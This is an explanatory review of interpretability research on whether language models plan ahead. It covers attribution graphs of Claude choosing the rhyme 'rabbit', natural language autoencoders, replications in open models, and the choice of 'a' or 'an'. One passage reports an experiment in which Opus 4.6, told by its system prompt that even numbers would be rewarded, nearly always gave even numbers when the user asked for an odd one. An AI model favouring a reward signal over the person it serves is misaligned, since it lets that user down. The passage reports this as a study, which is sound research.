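The most basic worry is that the transcoder may produce the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. An indirect path in the graph, such as the one from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", could then be missing from the original. Ameisen and colleagues call a match between the two mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness" and measured it by making the same change to both models and comparing the effects. In the 18-layer model, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The differences grew in later layers. They also removed features one at a time from the original model on 20 prompts. The effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted.

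Cross-layer transcoders may systematically misrepresent how a model reaches its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial model whose true computation is known. The transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, yet still matched the model's behaviour. The usual penalties on active features can encourage this. On the Dallas prompt, a transcoder with this fault might have a "Dallas" feature write "Austin" directly to later layers even if the original model always goes through Texas. The direct path from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found could therefore be an artefact. The evidence for the Texas step is stronger, because the swap that produced "Sacramento" took place in Claude itself.

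This fault casts more doubt on claims about the order of steps across layers than on claims about positions in the text. A transcoder feature reads and writes at a single position, so it can merge steps that the original model carries out in different layers at that position, but it cannot move information to an earlier token. So a finding that a model represented a word several tokens in advance is more reliable than a finding that it did one step before another within a forward pass.

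### How far the results generalise

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as "existence proofs", meaning that each one shows that a mechanism operates in at least one context. These cases are biased towards mechanisms that the method can detect, so they cannot show how often the model plans or how often it recognises a harmful request too late.

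Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint replication with researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up structures in the model's activity. For example, other researchers had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits.

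### What outsiders can check

In May 2025, Anthropic released free software for making attribution graphs, along with a website run by Neuronpedia where people can make them without installing anything. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), users can trace a model's response to their own prompts, share annotated graphs, and change features to see the effect on the output. The software initially covered two small models. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists others, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion parameters and versions of Google's Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion.

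Outside researchers have checked some of the basic findings. The joint replication found the Texas step in Gemma-2-2B, again alongside a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a task that researchers had previously analysed by other means. In that task, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1711 to "17" and should complete the year with a number above 11. The graphs contained sensible features, such as one that suppresses numbers below 11, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

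Researchers can also use the tools to address some of the method's limits. Gemma-2-2B has transcoders of both kinds, so anyone who suspects that a cross-layer transcoder has merged two steps can trace the same prompt with single-layer ones. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users include readable attention components, developed at Fudan University, in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. For models without a public transcoder, researchers can train their own with *CLT-Forge* (2026), although its graphs still hold attention fixed and training still takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for a nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

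Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed, so outsiders can explore the graphs Anthropic published for it but cannot trace new prompts or repeat the interventions. They can only look for the same mechanisms in open models, and if they don't find one, that may be because the open model works differently.

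## Claude choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word of the second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense.

A model could write a rhyming line by improvising: it would write most of the line with no particular ending in mind, then look for a last word that fits both the meaning and the rhyme. Or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the researchers expected improvisation and set out to show that the model did not plan. They thought the graph for "rabbit" would have two parallel paths, one for meaning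 and one for rhyme.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

When the researchers traced back from "rabbit", they instead found important parts of the computation at the newline, the token that separates the two lines. The model had not yet written any of the second line at that point.

The path starts at "it", the end of the first line, where features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et" are active. These activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. The "rabbit" features promote "say rabbit" features just before the last word of the second line, and those raise the probability of "rabbit". The full graph also includes features that promote words with an "ab" sound like the one in "grab". Lindsey and colleagues also describe a feature in a late layer that is active just before "rabbit" but makes the word less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence,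 though they are unsure.

The model had more than one candidate at the newline, including "habit", which it never wrote. Lindsey and colleagues count this as a sign of planning, because the model seems to consider alternatives as well as predict its own output. Only an intervention can show whether those candidates influence the line.

### Changing the word at the newline

The researchers therefore intervened in Claude itself. At the newline, they suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound, and injected features for other words and sounds. In the first tests they measured only the probability of the last word. The interventions strongly affected it, although the model produces that word several tokens later.

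The feature for "green", one of the injected words, came from another poem, where it played the role that "rabbit" plays here. It also responds to "green" in ordinary text, even when the word is misspelled, so the model seems to represent a word it is planning in much the same way as a word it has read.

Next, the researchers tried one intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green". The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

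This is the best evidence that the model plans the rhyme at the newline. If adding "green" only made the model more likely to write "green" next, it should have worked best just before the last word. *Planning or Improvisation* (Jacopin, 2026) found that pattern in small open models, where even randomly chosen features usually had their largest effect at the last position before the output. Jacopin points out that an effect at a single position is compatible with improvisation if that position comes right before the rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect came a whole line earlier, at the newline, where features for the rhyme word were already active.

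The size of the effect is harder to judge. The position test used one poem. Jacopin notes that the study gives no numerical steering strength or baseline probability, and that it used only one hand-picked feature for each condition. In one of Jacopin's own experiments, replacing the injected feature with another for the same rhyme changed the effect by four orders of magnitude.

### Writing towards the rhyme

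Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the plan affects the words before the last one. They made a second graph, this time for "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It contains the same "rabbit" features at the newline, and these promote a group of features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". The model seems to have begun a comparison because it is a convenient way to get from a man's hunger to a rabbit.

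When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". This meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning.

The researchers then let the model rewrite the whole line, taking 500 samples for each intervention. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The second result suggests that the rhyme matters mainly when the model picks candidate words at the newline. If the model also checked the rhyme at the end of the line, it should have avoided "green", although a strong enough injection could have overridden that check.

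To test whether this worked beyond a single couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green" after one injection and "loved to chat like a rabbit" after the other. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word, or the researchers may have counted near misses.

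The model can evidently build a line around an ending that someone else has chosen. As with the swap that produced "Sacramento", mere damage to the model would be unlikely to have this effect. But the 70% measures only how often imposed plans succeed, so it can't be used to estimate how often the model makes a plan of its own.

### Why plans turned up in only half the poems

In a footnote, Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that in the other poems the cross-layer transcoder may not have captured these features, or the model may not always plan.

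Attribution graphs could easily miss a plan that exists. A rare rhyme word may have no feature of its own, in which case the plan would be hidden in an error node. The model might also have a vaguer plan, such as a rhyme sound and a topic, which researchers would not label as a planned word.

It is also plausible that the model plans some rhymes and improvises others. After a first line that ends in "day", it has dozens of common rhymes available, so it loses little by waiting. Few words rhyme with "grab it", and a second line written without a rhyme in mind could easily become impossible to finish well. If so, the "grab it" couplet is the kind of poem in which planning is most useful, and the rate of planning would depend heavily on which first lines the researchers tried.

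Activation patching, which doesn't require features, could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would take a poem in which they had found no planned word, replace the activations at its newline with those from a poem with a different rhyme, and see whether the ending changed. A change would mean that the newline held something the transcoder had missed. Otherwise, the model might have chosen the rhyme later or stored it at another token. Jacopin ran this kind of test on a small Google model and found no plan at the newline, but that result is weak evidence about Claude.

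### Describing the model's activity in English

Researchers at Anthropic later returned to the same couplet with a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English, rather than a fixed set of features.

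A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the residual stream from one token at one layer and writes a description of it. The reconstructor predicts the original vector from the description alone. If the prediction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the vector.

In more detail, the verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one point in the prompt, the researchers replace a token's usual vector with the one they want it to describe. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study, plus a final learned step that converts its activity at the last token into a reconstruction. If h is the original vector and z is the description, the reconstruction loss is

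loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖², with z written by verbalizer(h).

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small one. The researchers report the result as variance explained,

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average vector. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, for example, and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the variance explained is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders for the Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

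The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the variance explained rose. The researchers therefore begin by training both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They give Opus passages that break off partway and ask it to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point to predict what comes next. This initial training alone gives a variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4.

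It also makes plans harder to study, because it trains the verbalizer to write about likely continuations. Given a vector that represents a carrot, a nursery rhyme and the sound of "grab it", the verbalizer might mention a rabbit even if the vector doesn't represent one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could in principle make inferences beyond what the vector contains.

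The descriptions of the couplet don't show whether the model had chosen the rhyme or only represented the topic. Anthropic published one in its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 (the safety and capability report that accompanies a new model), and called the tool that produced it an activation oracle. At the newline after "grab it", the tool described a children's verse that was about to reveal an animal, with a rabbit as the obvious answer. Some of the continuations it suggested ended in "rabbit". Anthropic concluded only that the model saw the text as a children's rhyme about a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues go further, saying their own descriptions suggest a plan to end the couplet with that word. Supporting this stronger conclusion requires an intervention.

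### Turning the rabbit into a mouse

The autoencoder makes one possible, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into a vector. The researchers took the description of the newline and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction, Δ. Then they added this direction to the model's own activity, at the newline only:

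h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

Here α sets the strength. At 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original.

At that strength and above, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some of the other outputs were partly broken. In one, the model added a comment that it meant the line to be slightly humorous.

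The edit had put the word "mouse" into the description, so the direction may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice. The researchers concede this, but they have a second experiment that avoids the problem. The system prompt suggested that Opus 4.6 would be rewarded for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular answer. An edited description can therefore affect behaviour through its meaning, but the experiment does not show that this happened in the couplet.

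The Opus 4.6 experiment is also narrower than the earlier one. The researchers steered only at the newline, so they cannot compare its effect with that of other positions. The new line does not clearly test backward planning because it keeps "like", which suits a mouse as well as a rabbit. Anthropic had published this couplet nearly a year before the system card, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training and could have been recalling a known ending.

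A stricter version of the test failed in Opus 4.6. The researchers replaced the whole vector at the newline with the reconstruction from the edited description, instead of adding a direction, and the model did not change its rhyme. When they did the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the 2025 study had located the planning, the model consistently wrote "mouse".

The Haiku result is in an appendix but deserves more attention, because it confirms that the model plans at the newline using a method that needs no transcoder or hand-picked features. For Opus 4.6, the successful steering is some evidence that activity at the newline influences the rhyme, but there is weaker evidence that this activity contains a definite plan. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that the model may spread it over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too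 inaccurate.

Some evidence supports the first suggestion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied versions of a small Alibaba model that had learned to keep a secret word. For six of the words, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed the secret more reliably when they gave it activity from an earlier layer. An autoencoder they trained to read 28 layers at once did better on these words.

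### Invented details

Many of the verbalizer's statements are false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the description of the couplet quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's statements about a text's theme were plausible, but only 24% of its statements about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which makes the claim about the rabbit more credible than the quotation about the jacket.

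These figures cover claims that anyone can check against the text. Claims about a plan cannot be checked this way, and the method's own measure of success does little to confirm them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out a vector while being wrong about what the vector does.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides a striking example. Its authors trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, another small Alibaba model. One began with ordinary summaries, and the other with summaries that Claude had written to be false. After training, they explained 70% and 68% of the variance. Yet 99.3% of the second one's claims were implausible. (The first one's record was also poor, at 92.4%.)

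False summaries may score well mainly because of a few correct details. Even these summaries usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly. When the experimenters trained an autoencoder using only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with that token, it explained 67% of the variance. An autoencoder could therefore score well at a newline with a summary that contained little more than the fact that a line of verse had just ended, and anything it added about rabbits would hardly affect the score.

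Later work has partly solved the problem. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which another language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied this supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that longer training could make the descriptions less informative about, for example, the method a model used to solve a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving.

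### Answering English messages in Russian

The same tool produced a finding outside poetry. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English that they couldn't sleep at 3 a.m. and were drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

The system card reports that the model represented Russian before it reached the word "vodka", which seems the obvious cue. At "next", in "the next room", the verbalizer described the text as opening with Russian. A few words later, at "sitting", it described a message in broken English, probably translated from Russian. In a separately trained set of readable features, one that stands for Russia also became active at "next". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

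Anthropic examined five such transcripts, in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The researchers ran the verbalizer on each token and searched the descriptions for names of languages. In every transcript, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently in the descriptions, starting well before the model wrote any of it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

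The descriptions also helped the researchers find the cause. In them, the model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They later found such examples.

This is a weaker case of planning than the couplet. The model formed an early representation of a belief about the user, which may have determined the language of the reply without any plan for its words. The agreement between two methods makes it likely that the information was there, and the training data explains why the model would act on it. However, the researchers did not report the direct causal test of suppressing the representation to see whether the model would go back to English.

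The model switched to Russian in all five transcripts. They therefore can't show how often it suspected that a user spoke Russian but answered in English anyway, so an early mention of Russian might be a poor predictor of a Russian reply.

The poems also don't show how often Claude plans. Every prompt called for a rhyme, which restricts the words before it more than a later word does in most prose. Estimating how often Claude plans would require a large random sample of texts and a test that does not depend on finding the right feature. Outsiders can run such tests only on open models, and Jacopin found no plan at the newline in any of four small ones.

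## Rhyme planning tested in open models

Researchers tested open models several times in 2026 for the kind of rhyme planning found in Claude. In most of the models, changing the activity at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second. Changing it at the newline, where Claude had planned the rhyme "rabbit", changed the rhyme in only two. The researchers disagree about whether these results show planning, though their measurements agree more closely.

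### Steering towards a new rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested the widest range of models, 23 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "king", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of each family's lines to calculate steering vectors and kept the other 20 for testing.

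Each vector is 1.5 times the difference between two families' average activity at one layer and token position, as in the example of "pain" and "sick". Averaging removes most of what is particular to each line, so the difference should mainly reflect the rhyme. The researchers added the vector once, at the same layer and position in a new first line, and then let the model write the second line. For each model and pair of families, they kept the layer and position that worked best.

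After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, Gemma-2-9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

In most models, steered lines ended with a word from the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were among the models weakest at rhyming, such as the version of Gemma-3-1B without instruction training. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters.

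Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers, but only Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B responded strongly at the newline. Individual features show a similar difference. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" also tends to be active at the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second line, which completes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B does not respond to the newline in this way.

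Steering towards a particular word was harder. The researchers steered the two Gemma models at the newline to make them end a line with "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. These models may therefore plan the rhyme sound early, but not the particular word.

Jacopin criticises the comparison between models because multiplying the steering vector by 1.5 has very different effects in different models. The vector had a length of 4 in Llama-3.2-1B and 116 in Gemma-2-2B. In Jacopin's own runs, steering halved the rhyming rate of one Llama model but could raise the rate of Gemma-2-2B. However, Jacopin steered at a fixed layer, about four-fifths of the way through the model, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer in each model. The criticism is a good reason to distrust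 small differences between models, but it casts less doubt on the basic effect.

### Readable at the newline, but rarely used

Ma and Rui tested separately whether the rhyme is readable at the newline and whether the model uses it there. For the first question, they gave models the first lines of 1,200 couplets by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained probes at the newline and at the first token of the second line to predict the rhyme word each model would write. If information about the ending built up as the model wrote, probes at the later position should do at least as well.

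The newline probe did clearly better in the largest model of each family, but there was no clear difference in the smaller Qwen and Llama models. In Gemma 3, the newline probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui used activation patching to find out what the models rely on. They wrote five pairs of prompts, with the two prompts in each pair differing only in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran a model on the "doom" version, replaced its activity at one position with activity from the "dread" version, and counted how often the second line rhymed with "dread". The prompts included the first few words of the second line, so a patch at the newline had to influence more than the next token.

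The table gives the share of lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activity at all layers.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

So the rhyme can be read at the newline in the large Qwen and Llama models, but these models get it from somewhere else. Size alone cannot explain why Gemma-3-27B differs, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

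Patching one layer at a time showed how the rhyme moves in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word worked well and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30, the effect of patching the last word dropped sharply, while the effect of patching the newline rose to a peak of 63% at layer 33. This suggests that the model copies the rhyme to the newline at about this depth, so patching the last word in later layers comes too late.

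The 63% is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. But the shift itself is well supported, because when Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering vectors and many more prompts, steering at the newline succeeded in 85% to 95% of cases between layers 30 and 40.

They also looked for the attention heads that do the copying by ranking heads on their attention from the newline to the last word, then replacing the outputs of the top few at the newline. Replacing up to three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five, all in layers 28 and 30, changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

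In a stricter test, the researchers isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the newline. They changed the activity at the last word and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline, then reran the original prompt with only those outputs inserted. The rhyme changed in 57% of cases, about nine-tenths of the highest rate reached by replacing the newline's whole residual stream at one layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

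These experiments show that the copy at the newline can determine the rhyme, but the model may not depend on it. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked only the last word. It failed when they blocked both, so it seems to have two routes to the same information. This would also explain why patching the newline works less well than patching the last word. Patching the newline leaves the old rhyme available at the last word, whereas patching the last word also changes what the model copies to the newline.

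Gemma-2-9B seems to use both positions too. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the last word and the newline while the model writes the second line. In four examples, they inserted only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between two continuations.

### A replication and its correction

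*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported that the Claude result replicated in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In one test, Gemma had to finish a four-line poem that ended "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around", trying each token position in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% at every position except the last, where it rose to 46%.

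But at that position the model was about to write the rhyme word, so the effect is not evidence of planning, unlike the effect at the newline in Claude.

Jacopin corrected the paper in July, after peer review and further experiments. In the revised version, Jacopin reports that an effect at a single position replicates, but at a different position, and that the newline is "causally inert" in these models.

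The correction also narrows a second claim. The first version said that only transcoder features could reveal planning, because six other methods had failed. The revision limits that claim to the six methods as tested, since Maar and colleagues had used simple averages to change rhymes. The results may differ partly because the studies scored success differently. Jacopin checked whether a particular target became the model's most likely next word, while Maar and colleagues counted any word with the right rhyme at the end of the line.

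In a September follow-up, Jacopin made the test more like the original by ending the prompt at the newline and steering there, so that the model had to write the whole last line. In Gemma-2-2B, the steering was strong enough to make the injected word "around" the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not shift the rhyme at the end of the line towards "around". A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about".

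Jacopin also tried patching, in case those tests had failed because they steered with the wrong features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line and, at the newline after that word, replaced one poem's activations with the other's at every layer. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a true rate of about 1.4%.

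The activity at the newline differed between the paired poems, so it contained some information about the word before it, but Gemma-2-2B did not use that information for the rhyme.

Jacopin considers three explanations: the models are too small to plan, they have a plan that the transcoders miss, or they improvise. The patching result makes it unlikely that the newline in Gemma-2-2B holds a plan that the transcoders miss. But the model may still use the rhyme before it reaches the end of the line, because information about the rhyme could pass to later tokens directly from the last word of the previous line. Ma and Rui found that in all the Gemma 3 models below 27 billion parameters, patching the newline had almost no effect, while patching that last word changed the rhyme in 37% to 90% of cases.

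### Fetching the rhyme near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models rhyme without using the newline. They had Qwen3-32B write couplets on 43 topics, kept 985 first lines, and asked models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to write the second. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or about 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

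They then made attribution graphs for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one couplet, the model followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The graph showed little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Partway through the line, features indicating that a line of verse is nearly over became active. These led attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features marked the line's end. The heads retrieved features for the sound of "stayed", which eventually made "laid" more likely.

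Attribution graphs hold attention fixed, so the researchers had to test the looking-back step by intervention. When they strengthened the "nearly over" features early in the line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner. Sometimes a model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features in couplets that the models had previously rhymed, the larger models rhymed in fewer than 20% of cases.

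Hanna and Ameisen next tested whether they could change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for that line's rhyming sound and activated those from another couplet at seven times their original strength. The largest model then ended its second line on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning.

The researchers found little backward planning. Steering did change the words in the middle of the line, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would. To check whether the new words suited the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered versions of each second line, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had chosen the words in the steered line to lead to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often when completing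 that version. It produced the rhyme about equally often in both.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, led up to it properly and made sense.

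The table compares the experiments.

| Study | Models | Method | Where an intervention changed the rhyme | Words before the rhyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steering with average differences | Last word in all; newline in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B | Favour the new rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Attribution graphs and feature steering | End of the first line, mainly in larger models | Change, but hardly favour the new rhyme |
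| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, up to 70 billion | Probes and patching | Last word in most; newline only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin, April, corrected July | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B | Feature steering | Last token before the rhyme | Not tested |
| Jacopin, September | Four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion | Feature steering, and patching in Gemma-2-2B | Close to the rhyme, not at the newline | First word changes, rhyme does not |

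### A plan or a sound to match

The results for the last word could also come from a model that doesn't plan. Ma and Rui's paired prompts differed only in that word, so replacing its activity at every layer is almost the same as changing "doom" to "dread" in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will then tend to rhyme with "dread", even if it looks up the sound only when it reaches the end of the line it is writing. The high success rates show where the model gets the sound it has to match, but not that it has already chosen an ending.

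Steering at the last word has the same problem. It may make the model treat "brick" as if it rhymed with "pain", and the model could then find a matching word only when it needs one. Maar and colleagues did rule out a simpler explanation, that steering just replaced a final token shared by all the words in a rhyme family. Most of the rhyming words were single tokens, and even those split into several often ended in different ones. But words with different tokens can still share a sound, so steering could still work by changing the sound the model tries to match.

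The newline is better evidence because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from elsewhere. Gemma-3-27B can use that information to determine the ending. But the five heads may copy only the sound of the first line's last word. The limited success in steering towards "light" or "night" also suggests that the newline represents a sound more than a chosen word. None of these open-model experiments found a plan for a particular word a whole line ahead, like Claude's plan for "rabbit".

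Still, a sound can be a rough plan if the model uses it to choose the words before the rhyme. The dispute therefore depends largely on the evidence for backward planning, which the researchers tested in different ways.

### What regenerating the last word shows

Maar and colleagues reply to the objection about sounds with a test. One of their models followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They removed the first line and asked the model to continue from "And stood for years, enduring every". Without the first line, the model has no "brick" to rhyme with. If it still writes a word from that rhyme family unusually often, the remaining words must make such a word more likely.

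As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often words from the other rhyme families appeared by chance, and every model exceeded it. The result also held for steered lines. With the first line removed, they led to the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

The words before the rhyme also favoured the new rhyme family. This is good evidence that steering affects more than the final choice of word, because otherwise the model would have written the same line as before up to the rhyme.

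But the test does not show how early planning begins. A model could improvise most of a line, look up the rhyme three or four words before the end, and write "bathed in a golden" to prepare for "light". It would still pass, because the test removes only the last word. The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found could work this way, and the two heads in Gemma-2-9B also mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

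Maar and colleagues also measured how soon steering changes the model's predictions. In one example, Gemma-3-27B's preferred next word had already changed after the first word of the second line. But an early change does not necessarily help the rhyme. A more informative test would remove the last two words of the line, then the last three, and so on, to see how much of the line the model needs before it favours the right ending.

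The topic of the lines could also explain part of the result. Many words that rhyme with "light" are about light and darkness, so a steering vector averaged over such lines may capture some of that theme as well as the sound. A line about a sunset could end in "light" or "night" without any planned rhyme. The researchers replaced training lines when too many ended in the same word. This reduces the risk, but different words in a rhyme family can still share a theme.

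Hanna and Ameisen's negative result also has limits. They left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word, so the model had a strong source for the new rhyme besides the words in between. This could hide a modest contribution from those words. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many, and the results in the larger models leaned slightly towards backward planning. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so they may have reached different conclusions partly because removing the first line makes the regeneration test more sensitive.

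The regeneration test is therefore good evidence that the rhyme influences the words just before it, even in small models. It does not show that planning is universal, if planning means choosing an ending before starting the line, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with "rabbit".

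## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun not yet written

To write "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant", even though the choice of article depends on the noun. If the model were going to write "bookkeeper", it should have written "a". Articles are a simpler test of backward planning than couplets because grammar determines which article is correct, while whether the middle of a line suits its rhyme can be debated.

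Before choosing the article, the model needs some information about which nouns are likely and how they begin, but it doesn't need to have settled on one. Suppose that after "is" it gives "accountant" a 60% chance of being the noun, "bookkeeper" 25% and "treasurer" 15%. It should then give "an" 60% and "a" 40%. If the selection step picks "a", that rules out "accountant", so the article also helps to determine the noun.

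*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* describes an early attempt to find out how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before writing the noun. The experimenters gave GPT-2 Large a prompt about picking a pear from a pear tree and then picking something from an apple tree. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon", it preferred "a", and setting one neuron's activity back to its value in the "apple" run recovered half of the difference. That neuron directly raises the probability of "an", but the experimenters did not work out how "apple" activates it. The model was also strongly biased towards "a". In a large sample of text where "an" occurred 12,000 times, "an" was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

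### From "accountant" to "an"

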